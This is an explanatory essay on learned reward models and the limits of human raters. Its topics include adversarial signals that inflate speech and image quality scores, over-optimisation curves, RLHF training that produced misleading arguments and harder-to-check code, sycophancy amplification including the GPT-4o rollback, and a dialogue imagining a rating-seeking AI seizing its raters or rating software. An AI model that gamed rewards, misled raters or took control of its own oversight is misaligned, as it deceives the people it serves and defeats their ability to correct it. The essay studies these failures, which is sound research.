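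The clearest recent evidence about learned scorers comes from speech, because researchers have checked it with listeners. Developers train speech-quality predictors on people's ratings of recordings, usually from 1 to 5, and use some of these predictors as rewards. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) took recordings that seven systems had cleaned of noise. They added a faint signal to each recording and adjusted the signal in 500 small steps to raise the average score from four predictors, with a penalty for moving far from the original recording.

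The added signal raised one system's score from 3.11 to 4.42 on a predictor called NISQA and from 2.96 to 3.45 on another, DNSMOS. Eleven listeners who work on speech processing compared the original and altered recordings side by side. They heard no improvement, and a statistical test limits the average change in perceived quality to 1.8 points out of 100 in either direction. The same listeners rated two of the competing systems 8.5 points apart, so they could hear real differences. NISQA had scored the six leading systems between 3.11 and 3.38, so the 1.31-point gain from the added signal was almost five times the range between them.

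That test measured quality, so the listeners may have heard some difference between the recordings without preferring either. Ochiai and colleagues also describe a stricter result by Lin and colleagues. By adding a signal at least 30 decibels below the speech, or at most about 3% of its amplitude, Lin and colleagues could make DNSMOS give a chosen score. Listeners couldn't tell the altered recordings from the originals.

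Such changes move some predictors more easily than others. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) attacked four predictors with changes of the same size. They counted an attack as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 points beyond the effect of the audio codec they used and at least one independent measure of the speech got worse. Attacks succeeded on 90% of recordings for NISQA, 21% for SSL-MOS, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS. The study did not include a listening test, so these figures show how far a predictor departs from other automatic measures, not how many of the changes were inaudible.

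Retraining SSL-MOS on the successful attacks helped only against attacks of the same kind. Two rounds of retraining cut the success rate of those attacks from 23% to 2%, but retraining on random changes worked about as well. An attack that used the predictor's gradients and changed each value in the sound wave by at most 0.002 still succeeded on almost every recording. Retraining also lowered the predictor's correlation with human ratings of unfamiliar recordings from 0.73 to 0.68. Alavi and Williamson suggest that the predictor had learned to give altered audio low scores and extended this to speech that was merely noisy.

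Image scorers have the same weakness. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes a single noise pattern, first published in 2022, that raises an image-quality score whatever the picture shows. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured how far an image reward model's score drops after the most damaging small change to a picture. As they trained an image generator on this reward, larger drops correlated with lower scores from two other reward models (−0.80 and −0.67). Those two models stood in for human preference and may share some of the same faults, so the correlations are only indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

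Some video reward models score latents, the compressed numbers from which a generator later produces the frames, instead of the finished video. This saves computation, but no human rater could inspect the input. In *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), 500 steps of training a generator against a fixed reward model of this kind brought the average score of its latents to 0.75, compared with 0.55 for latents of real videos. Meanwhile, the generated videos lost motion and a little image quality, which viewers could have seen, though they could not have seen the features that produced the high scores.

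Image changes that nobody designed as attacks can also affect how models perform. People can hardly see JPEG compression at quality settings above 70, but *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that the choice of setting changed how vision-language models (which take pictures and text as input) ranked on a test of depth perception. The ranking of nine models hardly changed on a test that depends more on the meaning of pictures.

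Invisible traces may even carry preferences from one model to another. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models passed on preferences, including one for owls, through their choices among nearly identical pictures. In two families of models, the chosen pictures also differed in JPEG quality. When the researchers matched the quality, the transfer no longer met their criterion for success, so compression may have carried part of the preference. A person checking those choices for a preference for owls would probably have found no sign of it.

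### Details that people see at once

Vision-language models now often replace human raters in robotics, because people can't watch every attempt. Early systems compared a camera image with a description such as "open the door" and used their similarity as the reward. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) found this signal too noisy and coarse for fine manipulation, and asked people to label some of the cases where the model was uncertain. On five simulated tasks, their method needed as little as half the human labels of earlier methods.

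Newer models answer questions about a whole video. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested them on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best models were close to perfect when success depended on an object visibly moving. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts touch, no model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from.

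Those results don't establish that the models perceive less than people, since contact is hard for anyone to judge from a video. OpenAI's evaluators made the same kind of mistake with the robot hand. *RoboReward* (2026) gives clearer examples. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, misjudged an attempt that left a drawer closed. It gave only 2 out of 5 when the robot opened the drawer, and full marks when the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. Anyone watching would have noticed these errors, and rewards like these would teach a robot to stop before finishing the job.

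More training data helps. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on labels from GPT-5-mini and compared it with other models on questions that people had answered. The table's middle column shows how often each model correctly compared two robot attempts, with "tie" as a possible answer. The last column shows how often the scores a model gave the two attempts separately didn't contradict its direct choice.

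| Model | Correct comparisons of attempts | Scores consistent with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no further training | 55.8% | 62.2% |
| RoboReward-4B | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | 68.1% |
| Model by Wang and colleagues | 83.2% | 71.9% |

Even the best model in the table gave contradictory judgments in more than a quarter of cases. Its separate scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.42, and its comparisons at 0.55. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the weakness in this field to a shortage of recorded failures, and they made more by altering successful attempts. This kind of limit comes from the model's training examples, so it can be removed without changing what human raters perceive.

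Reward models for pictures also miss things that people see. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) notes that two widely used scorers, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give almost the same score to different pictures made from one prompt and miss subtle differences. *VLIC* (2025) used a vision-language model to judge compressed images and found its judgments noisy when the images were very similar. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer helped, as it does with human raters whose errors are random.

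These systems can miss larger faults too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a wide range of rewards gave high scores to pictures that were visibly unrealistic and full of artefacts. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025), AI judges scoring how well a picture matched a text often gave higher scores after someone had brightened the picture or written a keyword across it. People can easily see these edits and would discount them.

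More precise measurement doesn't necessarily fix such errors. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) gave vision-language models tools that read the exact colour of a region, then tested them on visual illusions. The models sometimes dismissed a small but real difference as "effectively the same", and in compressed images they treated differences introduced by the compression as real. Their readings were more precise than human vision, but they had no reliable way to decide which differences mattered.

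### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

If people and machines form the same concepts despite their different senses, a few ratings might be enough to indicate which concept the raters mean. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in 2024 that large networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, and reasoned that all the data come from one world, so accurate models of the data should resemble each other. One test is to compare nearest neighbours. A vision network may represent a photograph of a lemon most like photographs of limes and oranges. If a language network represents the lemon's caption most like the captions of those same photographs, the two networks agree.

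The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI researcher John Wentworth developed, makes a similar claim about concepts. Anyone who wants to predict the world needs summaries that leave out most of the detail, and some of these summaries, called natural abstractions, are useful to almost any learner. "Tree" is probably one, since it predicts a lot about an object without describing every leaf. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant expects that an AI system would form a concept close to human happiness without any labelled examples. The other adds that alignment is harder if fewer of the things people care about are natural abstractions, because developers would have to teach the system those concepts as well as make it pursue them.

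One objection is that learners can converge only on what their data have in common. A network trained only on black-and-white pictures could not learn the hue of an individual picture if hue and lightness varied independently, no matter how many pictures it saw. Networks may also develop representations similar to each other's but not to people's, since they share training methods and much of their data. Two representations can also agree closely in their overall arrangement and still differ in the small directions that adversarial changes exploit.

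*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compared people's judgments of unnatural pictures with how badly generative image models predict the same pictures, and found both agreement and disagreement. One test used the Thatcher illusion, in which a face whose eyes and mouth have been turned upside down looks grotesque when upright but hardly strange when the whole face is inverted. On a standardised scale, people's sensitivity was 2.73 for upright faces and 1.09 for inverted ones. The medians for 25 models were 2.24 and 0.84, a close match for something nobody had explicitly taught them. People and models also reacted alike to many misplaced shadows. But people strongly disliked reflections whose hue was slightly wrong, while the models hardly responded to them and in this one respect resembled the colour-blind raters.

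*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) compared the mistakes that people and 18 vision networks made when sorting images into 16 categories. Both have to discard information, and their mistakes show which distinctions they lose. The paper concludes that the same principle of compression applies to both, but that the results are structured differently. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how much an image can change before a model's answers change, and found that this threshold differs strongly between models and between tasks.

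The speech experiment also tests, on a small scale, whether different predictors learn the same concept of quality. The added signal raised the scores of four predictors with different designs and training data, but it changed the score of a fifth, which the researchers had not targeted, by at most 0.03 points. When they targeted only DNSMOS, its score rose and the other predictors' scores fell. If all five had learned only the listeners' concept of quality, their scores would have moved together. The signal seems to have exploited patterns specific to each predictor, so an extra predictor can reveal the manipulation.

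The evidence suggests that human and machine concepts overlap broadly, but with gaps that are hard to predict. For example, a model may perceive faces as people do but not reflections. These gaps matter more when a model is used as a reward than in most other uses, because an error about one property can determine which output scores highest, even if the concepts match well on average.

Sharing human concepts wouldn't determine what a reward model values either. The Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues studied must have similar concepts of love and freedom, yet they ranked the words differently after training on the same ratings. The participant in the dialogue who expects an AI system to have a human-like concept of happiness also doubts that training on ratings would make the system pursue it. The reason is the same as for why training favours the human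 simulator in the vault example.

### Differences that nobody will ever notice

The colour-blind raters can't see differences in hue that their customers will notice. Similarly, a video may not show that a robot has left a screw loose, although the machine it was assembling will fail a year later. Such differences affect people even when raters can't perceive them. Because the raters would change their votes if they learned about these differences, the true value should include them, and a reward model that ignores them is wrong.

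Other differences have no effect on anyone. Listeners couldn't hear the signal that changed DNSMOS scores, and learning that a recording contained it would give them no reason to like the recording more or less. An ideal reward model would ignore the signal too. Developers can sometimes build a model to ignore such differences, and Lang and Forré analyse one case, in which raters' judgments stay the same under a known symmetry. A reward model that responds to the inaudible signal can do harm even though the signal itself does none, because the points it gives for the signal can outweigh those it gives for clearer speech.

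A difference may matter to human values even if nobody notices it. Suppose a museum replaces a painting with a perfect copy and destroys the original, and no one ever finds out. Every visitor has the same experience as before, so if only experiences matter, nothing of value has been lost. Many people would still object, because they wanted to see the painting itself and not just something that looked like it.

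The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument for their side in 1974. He imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, believing it is all real. Most readers don't want to be connected for life, which suggests that they care about more than how things seem to them. One objection is that people may refuse only because they dislike giving up the life they have. When Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they were already in such a machine, many preferred to stay. Their answers weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't show that only experience matters, since some people still chose reality.

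*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses a more extreme case. One participant in the discussion would accept a future in which happy people exist as computer emulations, because what a person is made of doesn't seem to affect the value of their life. The same participant would be horrified by a world of "zombies" that behave like happy people but have no experiences. An outside observer might be unable to tell these worlds apart, but the difference is still noticeable from the inside, because the emulated people would notice their own happiness and the zombies would notice nothing.

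If true value is what raters would endorse with full information, these questions depend on what people would say once they knew about the difference, even if they would never discover it themselves. By that definition, the inaudible signal doesn't matter, and the copied painting matters as much as informed people think it should. Raters' comparisons of outputs can't show how much that is, because the original and the copy get the same votes. Developers would have to describe the difference and ask people how much it matters. People could also say whether they care about the difference between emulations and zombies, but a reward model would still need some way to tell which of the two it was scoring.

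## What happens when a system is trained to maximise the learned reward

The last step of the inheritance argument is that the policy, the system trained on the reward model's scores, will neglect or exploit whatever raters miss. If the colour-blind raters' reward model ignores hue, the policy neglects it because training doesn't push hue in either direction. Exploitation is worse, because training then favours outputs that score highly but have low true value. These outputs may be too rare to show up when developers test the reward model, but training makes them more common because they score highly.

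### One faulty answer in a hundred

Suppose a policy writes answers whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, except that one answer in a hundred has a serious fault and is worth −10. The reward model scores every ordinary answer at exactly its true value. It gives every faulty answer 11, because raters missed the fault and liked the answer's confident tone. A developer who tests this reward model on random pairs of answers will find that it ranks 98% of the pairs correctly.

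The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers written (N) | Chance that the chosen answer is faulty | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 6% | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 26% | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 10.6 | −2.7 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 11.0 | −10.0 |

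Selection helps at first because it mostly removes poor ordinary answers. The true value peaks at N = 6. After that, selecting among ordinary answers brings little further improvement, while the chance that a batch contains a faulty answer keeps growing. The reward model is the same in every row, and the score it gives the selected answer rises throughout.

### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements of it in 2023. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

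In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the result that the gold score first rises with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, then stalls or falls. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the policy's output probabilities have not changed. For best-of-N selection, the conventional formula is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.0 for N = 6 and 3.6 for N = 100.

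Aouad and colleagues wanted to know how far a policy can usefully move when the reward model has learned from a given number of comparisons. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, they prove that the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K the distance the policy may move, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit, and it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold. The pattern also held when random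 noise reversed a third of the labels, as one would expect of errors that average out.

The decline can be large. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a study of creative writing, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose between two stories and then trained policies on the judges' choices. With a four-billion-parameter judge that reasons before choosing, a separate gold model's rating of the policy rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end of the recorded training. With a judge of the same size that answers immediately, the rating peaked at 961.

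The reasoning judges had been more accurate on a fixed set of stories, yet they trained policies with a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. In another test, a judge taken partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the finished judge, with 82.3%. Accuracy on fixed examples is the usual test of a reward model, but here the more accurate judge often trained the worse policy. However, the gold model was itself a judge that answers immediately, so it may have shared the immediate judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had another AI judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policies trained by immediate judges in 42, too close to half to settle the matter.

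Rewards based on written criteria can produce the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a policy trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on unfamiliar questions around step 240, then fell. Meanwhile, the score from the kind of reward used in training kept rising to 72%.

Maximising a flawed reward doesn't always make performance worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks them all correctly, so selecting the highest score does no harm. A system can also exploit flaws in the reward while its overall performance improves. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots with a reward model that scores what a camera shows, and found that their overall success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common.

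### The reward model's mistakes and the raters' mistakes

Experiments with a gold model measure only one kind of exploitation. They define the gold model's verdicts as correct, so the policy can exploit only the errors the smaller reward model made in learning those verdicts. In practice, people provide the labels, and their verdicts can also be wrong.

A developer can tell the two kinds of exploitation apart by showing the highest-scoring outputs to raters and checking the outputs independently. If raters dislike the outputs, the policy has exploited a mistake specific to the reward model, as with the faint signal that raised speech-quality scores without improving the sound for listeners. If raters approve of outputs that the independent check shows are bad, the policy has exploited the raters' mistake, as with the robot hand in front of the camera.

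Fresh ratings of the policy's outputs help with the first kind, because raters mark down whatever the reward model had overrated. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. New ratings only reinforce the second kind of error. Lang and colleagues' theorem on deceptive inflation describes this kind of exploitation, but measuring how often it happens requires an experiment with human raters and a reliable way to check their verdicts.

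### A test with human raters

Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024, using the programming task described earlier and a reading task. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Readers without a time limit had established the correct answers.

The models had seven billion parameters and were already modest for 2024. The researchers trained them with three different rewards:

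- For one reading model, the reward model had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same type.
- For the other reading model, it had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers.
- For programming, the reward was the crude stand-in for raters based on the two simplest tests, not a learned model.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters saw outputs from before and after training for 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

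| Reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' correctness, so almost none of the increase in approval was justified. The false positive rate rose by as much as 24.1 points on reading questions and by 18.3 points on programs. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than chance. They were trying at least as hard as before, since on programs they spent slightly longer after the models were trained (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

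The raters' comments and the outputs themselves suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations that raters found convincing. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people look for first. Wrong programs could now pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, although training had never used those tests. In one case, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the full test set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The program from after training passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test the rater tried.

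Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more correct, and their false positive rate rose much less. The main result therefore comes from the difference between the reward and true value, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing passage

The reading results are weaker evidence than they appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reading reward model received the passage during policy training, so both could reward arguments for plausibility but hardly for correctness. The policy received only the beginning of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these beginnings, it classified 86 to 89% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. A policy without that information can seldom do better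 than guess the answer, and the only reliable way to raise its score is to argue more persuasively.

They first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward, in which the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy model that could read it, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the new model and instructions with the old truncated passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They did not repeat the human study, rerun the task-specific reward or test a corrected version of the programming task.

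The programming task had a milder form of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Programs longer than 384 tokens were also cut short, which may have favoured dense code. In *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a forum version of their critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

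The forum version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that truncation is common in popular training software, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage imitates a rater who has no time to check a long text. They add that the deception was unintended because they never rewarded or requested it, although the flaws in the reward were part of the design.

The second argument in the reply has some merit, since raters do leave long material unread. But a rater with three minutes can still look up a quotation, which is impossible for a model without the passage. The reading experiments are best understood as a test of an extreme perceptual limit, because the policy had almost no opportunity to earn reward through correct answers. The corrected run suggests that when a policy can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, optimisation may improve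 correctness even though the reward model learned from imperfect human votes. The programming result is better evidence that training can make errors harder for people to find, but the reward in that experiment consisted of two simple tests.

### How a preference for agreement grows

Exploitation doesn't require a badly fitted reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a policy is trained on a reward model that reproduces raters' preferences exactly. Ideal training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model multiplies the probability of each answer by

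e^(βr),

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters prefer agreement to correction by 70 to 30. If all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another, the fitted reward for agreeing is 0.85 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.85β). The policy agrees 50% of the time at β = 1, about 70% at β = 2 and about 93% at β = 4, although the raters' preference remains 70 to 30. A model that starts out strongly favouring correction is much harder to shift towards agreement. If it initially agrees 0.1% of the time, it still agrees only 3% of the time at β = 4.

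Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with a mistaken user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As N increased, best-of-N selection made mistaken agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, which were the majority.

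Average rewards reliably predict the effect of optimisation only while optimisation is weak. Shapira and colleagues show that if a few agreeing answers have extremely high rewards, strong optimisation can increase agreement even though agreeing answers score lower on average. In principle, developers can counter this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees. In the simple example, a penalty of 0.85 would hold the policy at 30% agreement. But developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

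Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because people with false beliefs then judge whether they should be corrected. They did not test this. Most chatbot users who click "thumbs up" are rating answers to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

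The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

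Several checks failed to stop the release. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small comparison test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results from users. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

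Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, take hands-on testing more seriously, and sometimes offer new models to volunteers first. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up data, which it describes as often useful. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of such data risky.

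Because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish their separate effects, its account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The account does suggest that the policy exploited the raters' limits more than the reward model's. If the reward model had scored flattery highly but users hadn't liked it, the comparison test should have exposed the difference. But the users in that test shared a limit with the users who had supplied the feedback, since both judged replies before they could know the results of following them.

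### How wrong can a reward model safely be?

An assistant that flatters its users is a much milder outcome than the deaths that Yudkowsky predicts in item 20 of his list. The researchers Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss what could connect the two in their 2023 dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model would be catastrophic, and Wentworth replies that the model has to be roughly right everywhere.

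Wentworth's general principle is that the danger lies in generalisation, not approximation. A short calculation supports this. If the score never differs from true value by more than ε, the output with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best output available, because the score may be up to ε too high for the first and up to ε too low for the second. This bound holds under any amount of optimisation. A small average error does not guarantee such a bound. In the example with one faulty answer in a hundred, the average error is 0.21, but the error on a faulty answer is 21.

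Tyre objects that ordinary approximations go wrong too. At 20, he set out to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and soon shifted to lighter books. He argues that page count was simply an imperfect measure of what he wanted, and that "light books" was hardly an exotic situation in which it broke down. Both descriptions seem to fit. Page counts may have tracked what he learned fairly well while he chose books for other reasons, and stopped doing so once he chose books to raise the count. Tyre accepts that the most dangerous errors occur when a model is far from the truth in a region its data didn't cover.

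A commenter on the dialogue, who had proved theorems about the question with Drake Thomas, points out that strong optimisation can succeed even with unbounded errors. Suppose the score is true value plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve. An output that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, 5 points better in true value, and average true value keeps rising with the score. Strong optimisation fails if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from error.

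Another commenter doubts that errors are independent of true value, and the doubt seems justified for raters' mistakes. Hiding the result of an installation raises the rating only if the installation failed, so the error is largest where the true value is low.

### Fixed examples and the system's own outputs

Tyre also considers whose outputs people should rate. If they rate the policy's own outputs during training, they penalise the accidental misrepresentations they notice and approve of the ones they miss. Over many rounds, training could refine these into sophisticated deception. This suggests collecting ratings only for a fixed set of descriptions, perhaps from fiction and news reports, which no policy has adapted to please the raters.

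Tyre himself identifies the flaw in this proposal: once a reward model has learned from the fixed examples, a policy trained against it will find the outputs it overrates. Fixed examples prevent the ratings from rewarding ever better deception of people, but they also leave the reward model with no ratings of the unusual outputs that training later produces. The judges in Raychev and colleagues' study show that accuracy on fixed examples may reveal little about accuracy on those outputs.

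Tyre suggests a more hopeful version of the idea, in which a powerful AI system is given a trillion examples of happy situations, including a thousand awkward cases. People's concept of happiness is fuzzy, so the system wouldn't need to match it exactly. It would only need enough examples to rule out every difference that people care about. Wentworth agrees that a system that truly pursued such a concept might turn out all right, but he doubts that training on ratings would produce one.

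### Pursuing the ratings or what they stand for

Wentworth's reason is the same one that favours the human simulator in the vault example. A capable system will probably have concepts of both human happiness and the process that produces its ratings. Whenever the two point to different actions during training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward. This happens often because people regularly make errors of judgment.

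The difference between what a system pursues and what its raters want might be slight during training, but a system with more power could increase it enormously. If it had learned to pursue whatever looks good in a few snapshots of the world, it could arrange what the cameras show and neglect everything else. If it had learned to pursue approval from particular raters, it could lock them into suits that force their fingers onto the approval button, or take over the rating software and fill the database with approvals.

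Tyre replies that training would penalise such behaviour, because the real raters would give a terrible rating to a system that tried to imprison simulated ones. Wentworth answers that a system with an accurate model of its training would distinguish the two cases. Imprisoning simulated people lowers its ratings because the real raters are free to object, while imprisoning the real raters raises its ratings. A system seeking high ratings would therefore behave well in the simulation and disastrously outside it, without needing any long-term plan to deceive its trainers.

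The best case for Tyre's side is that training may never produce a system whose only goal is to do whatever the raters would reward. Early in training, a system has no detailed model of how its ratings arise, and "don't hurt people" is much easier to learn from them. That aversion might survive later training. This requires the system to generalise from separate penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people to a broad aversion to harming them, but not all the way to "do whatever the raters would reward". Tyre also notes that GPT-4 appeared to be quite general while working largely by overlapping rules of thumb. Similarly, people evolved a desire for status without having the concept explained to them, and that desire still motivates them in careers their ancestors couldn't have imagined.

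Wentworth expects rules of thumb to matter less in more capable systems, because he thinks general intelligence is mostly a search for ways to achieve a goal. He concedes that the outcome depends on how such systems develop, particularly whether they become much more capable during training or only after release. He separates his prediction from item 20, which is only the claim that perfectly maximising human ratings would be fatal. Item 20 does not cover whether training produces a system that tries to do so.

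Experiments with current methods don't show whether a system trained on ratings comes to pursue them as a goal. A policy can learn to write convincing wrong answers or flatter its users without any concept of a rater, because training only has to make those outputs more likely. The results of Wen and colleagues and the GPT-4o update are therefore consistent with either answer, though they support the more modest claim that training can exploit what raters miss. Wentworth's catastrophe also requires a system that pursues ratings as a goal and has enough power to seize control of them.

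Near the end, Tyre asks whether the problem would disappear if raters were omniscient. Wentworth says it mostly would, since ratings and true value would no longer conflict in training, although a system could still learn to value the ratings instead of what they describe. Tyre then proposes a weaker condition, that raters know everything the AI system knows. Wentworth answers "maybe", but says that even then training could favour harmful habits that never appear in the system's thoughts, where the raters would have looked for them.

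## Better-informed raters, AI raters and measured outcomes

No rater has all the information an AI system has, but developers can improve on a rater who has ten minutes and one camera angle. They can help raters check outputs, collect ratings after the consequences are known, have another model do the rating, or replace the rating with a measurement. The first premise of the inheritance argument is that each rating depends on what the rater perceives and how they judge it. The first three options leave that premise true but change how much information the rater has or who the rater is. Measurement removes the rater from the scoring of individual outputs.

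### Help with checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested one way to help raters check facts in chatbot answers. They used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini that careful human raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes what it finds and gives a verdict, and ran it 50 times on each sentence. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

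| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of five or six people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI fact-checker, with people rating the 280 sentences where it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the fact-checker's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving these sentences to people therefore produced about 30 more correct judgments, or 1.6% of all the sentences checked.

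The researchers then varied how much of the fact-checker's work people saw. Seeing its search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and made no significant difference where it was wrong. When people also saw its reasoning and verdict, they reached about 85% where it was right but did worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

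Quotations give a rater facts they had no time to find. The rater still has to decide what those facts show, whereas a verdict lets them skip that decision.

Part of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, and combining the fact-checker with unaided people gave 90.3% accuracy. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing people the fact-checker's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

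### When raters copy the AI's mistakes

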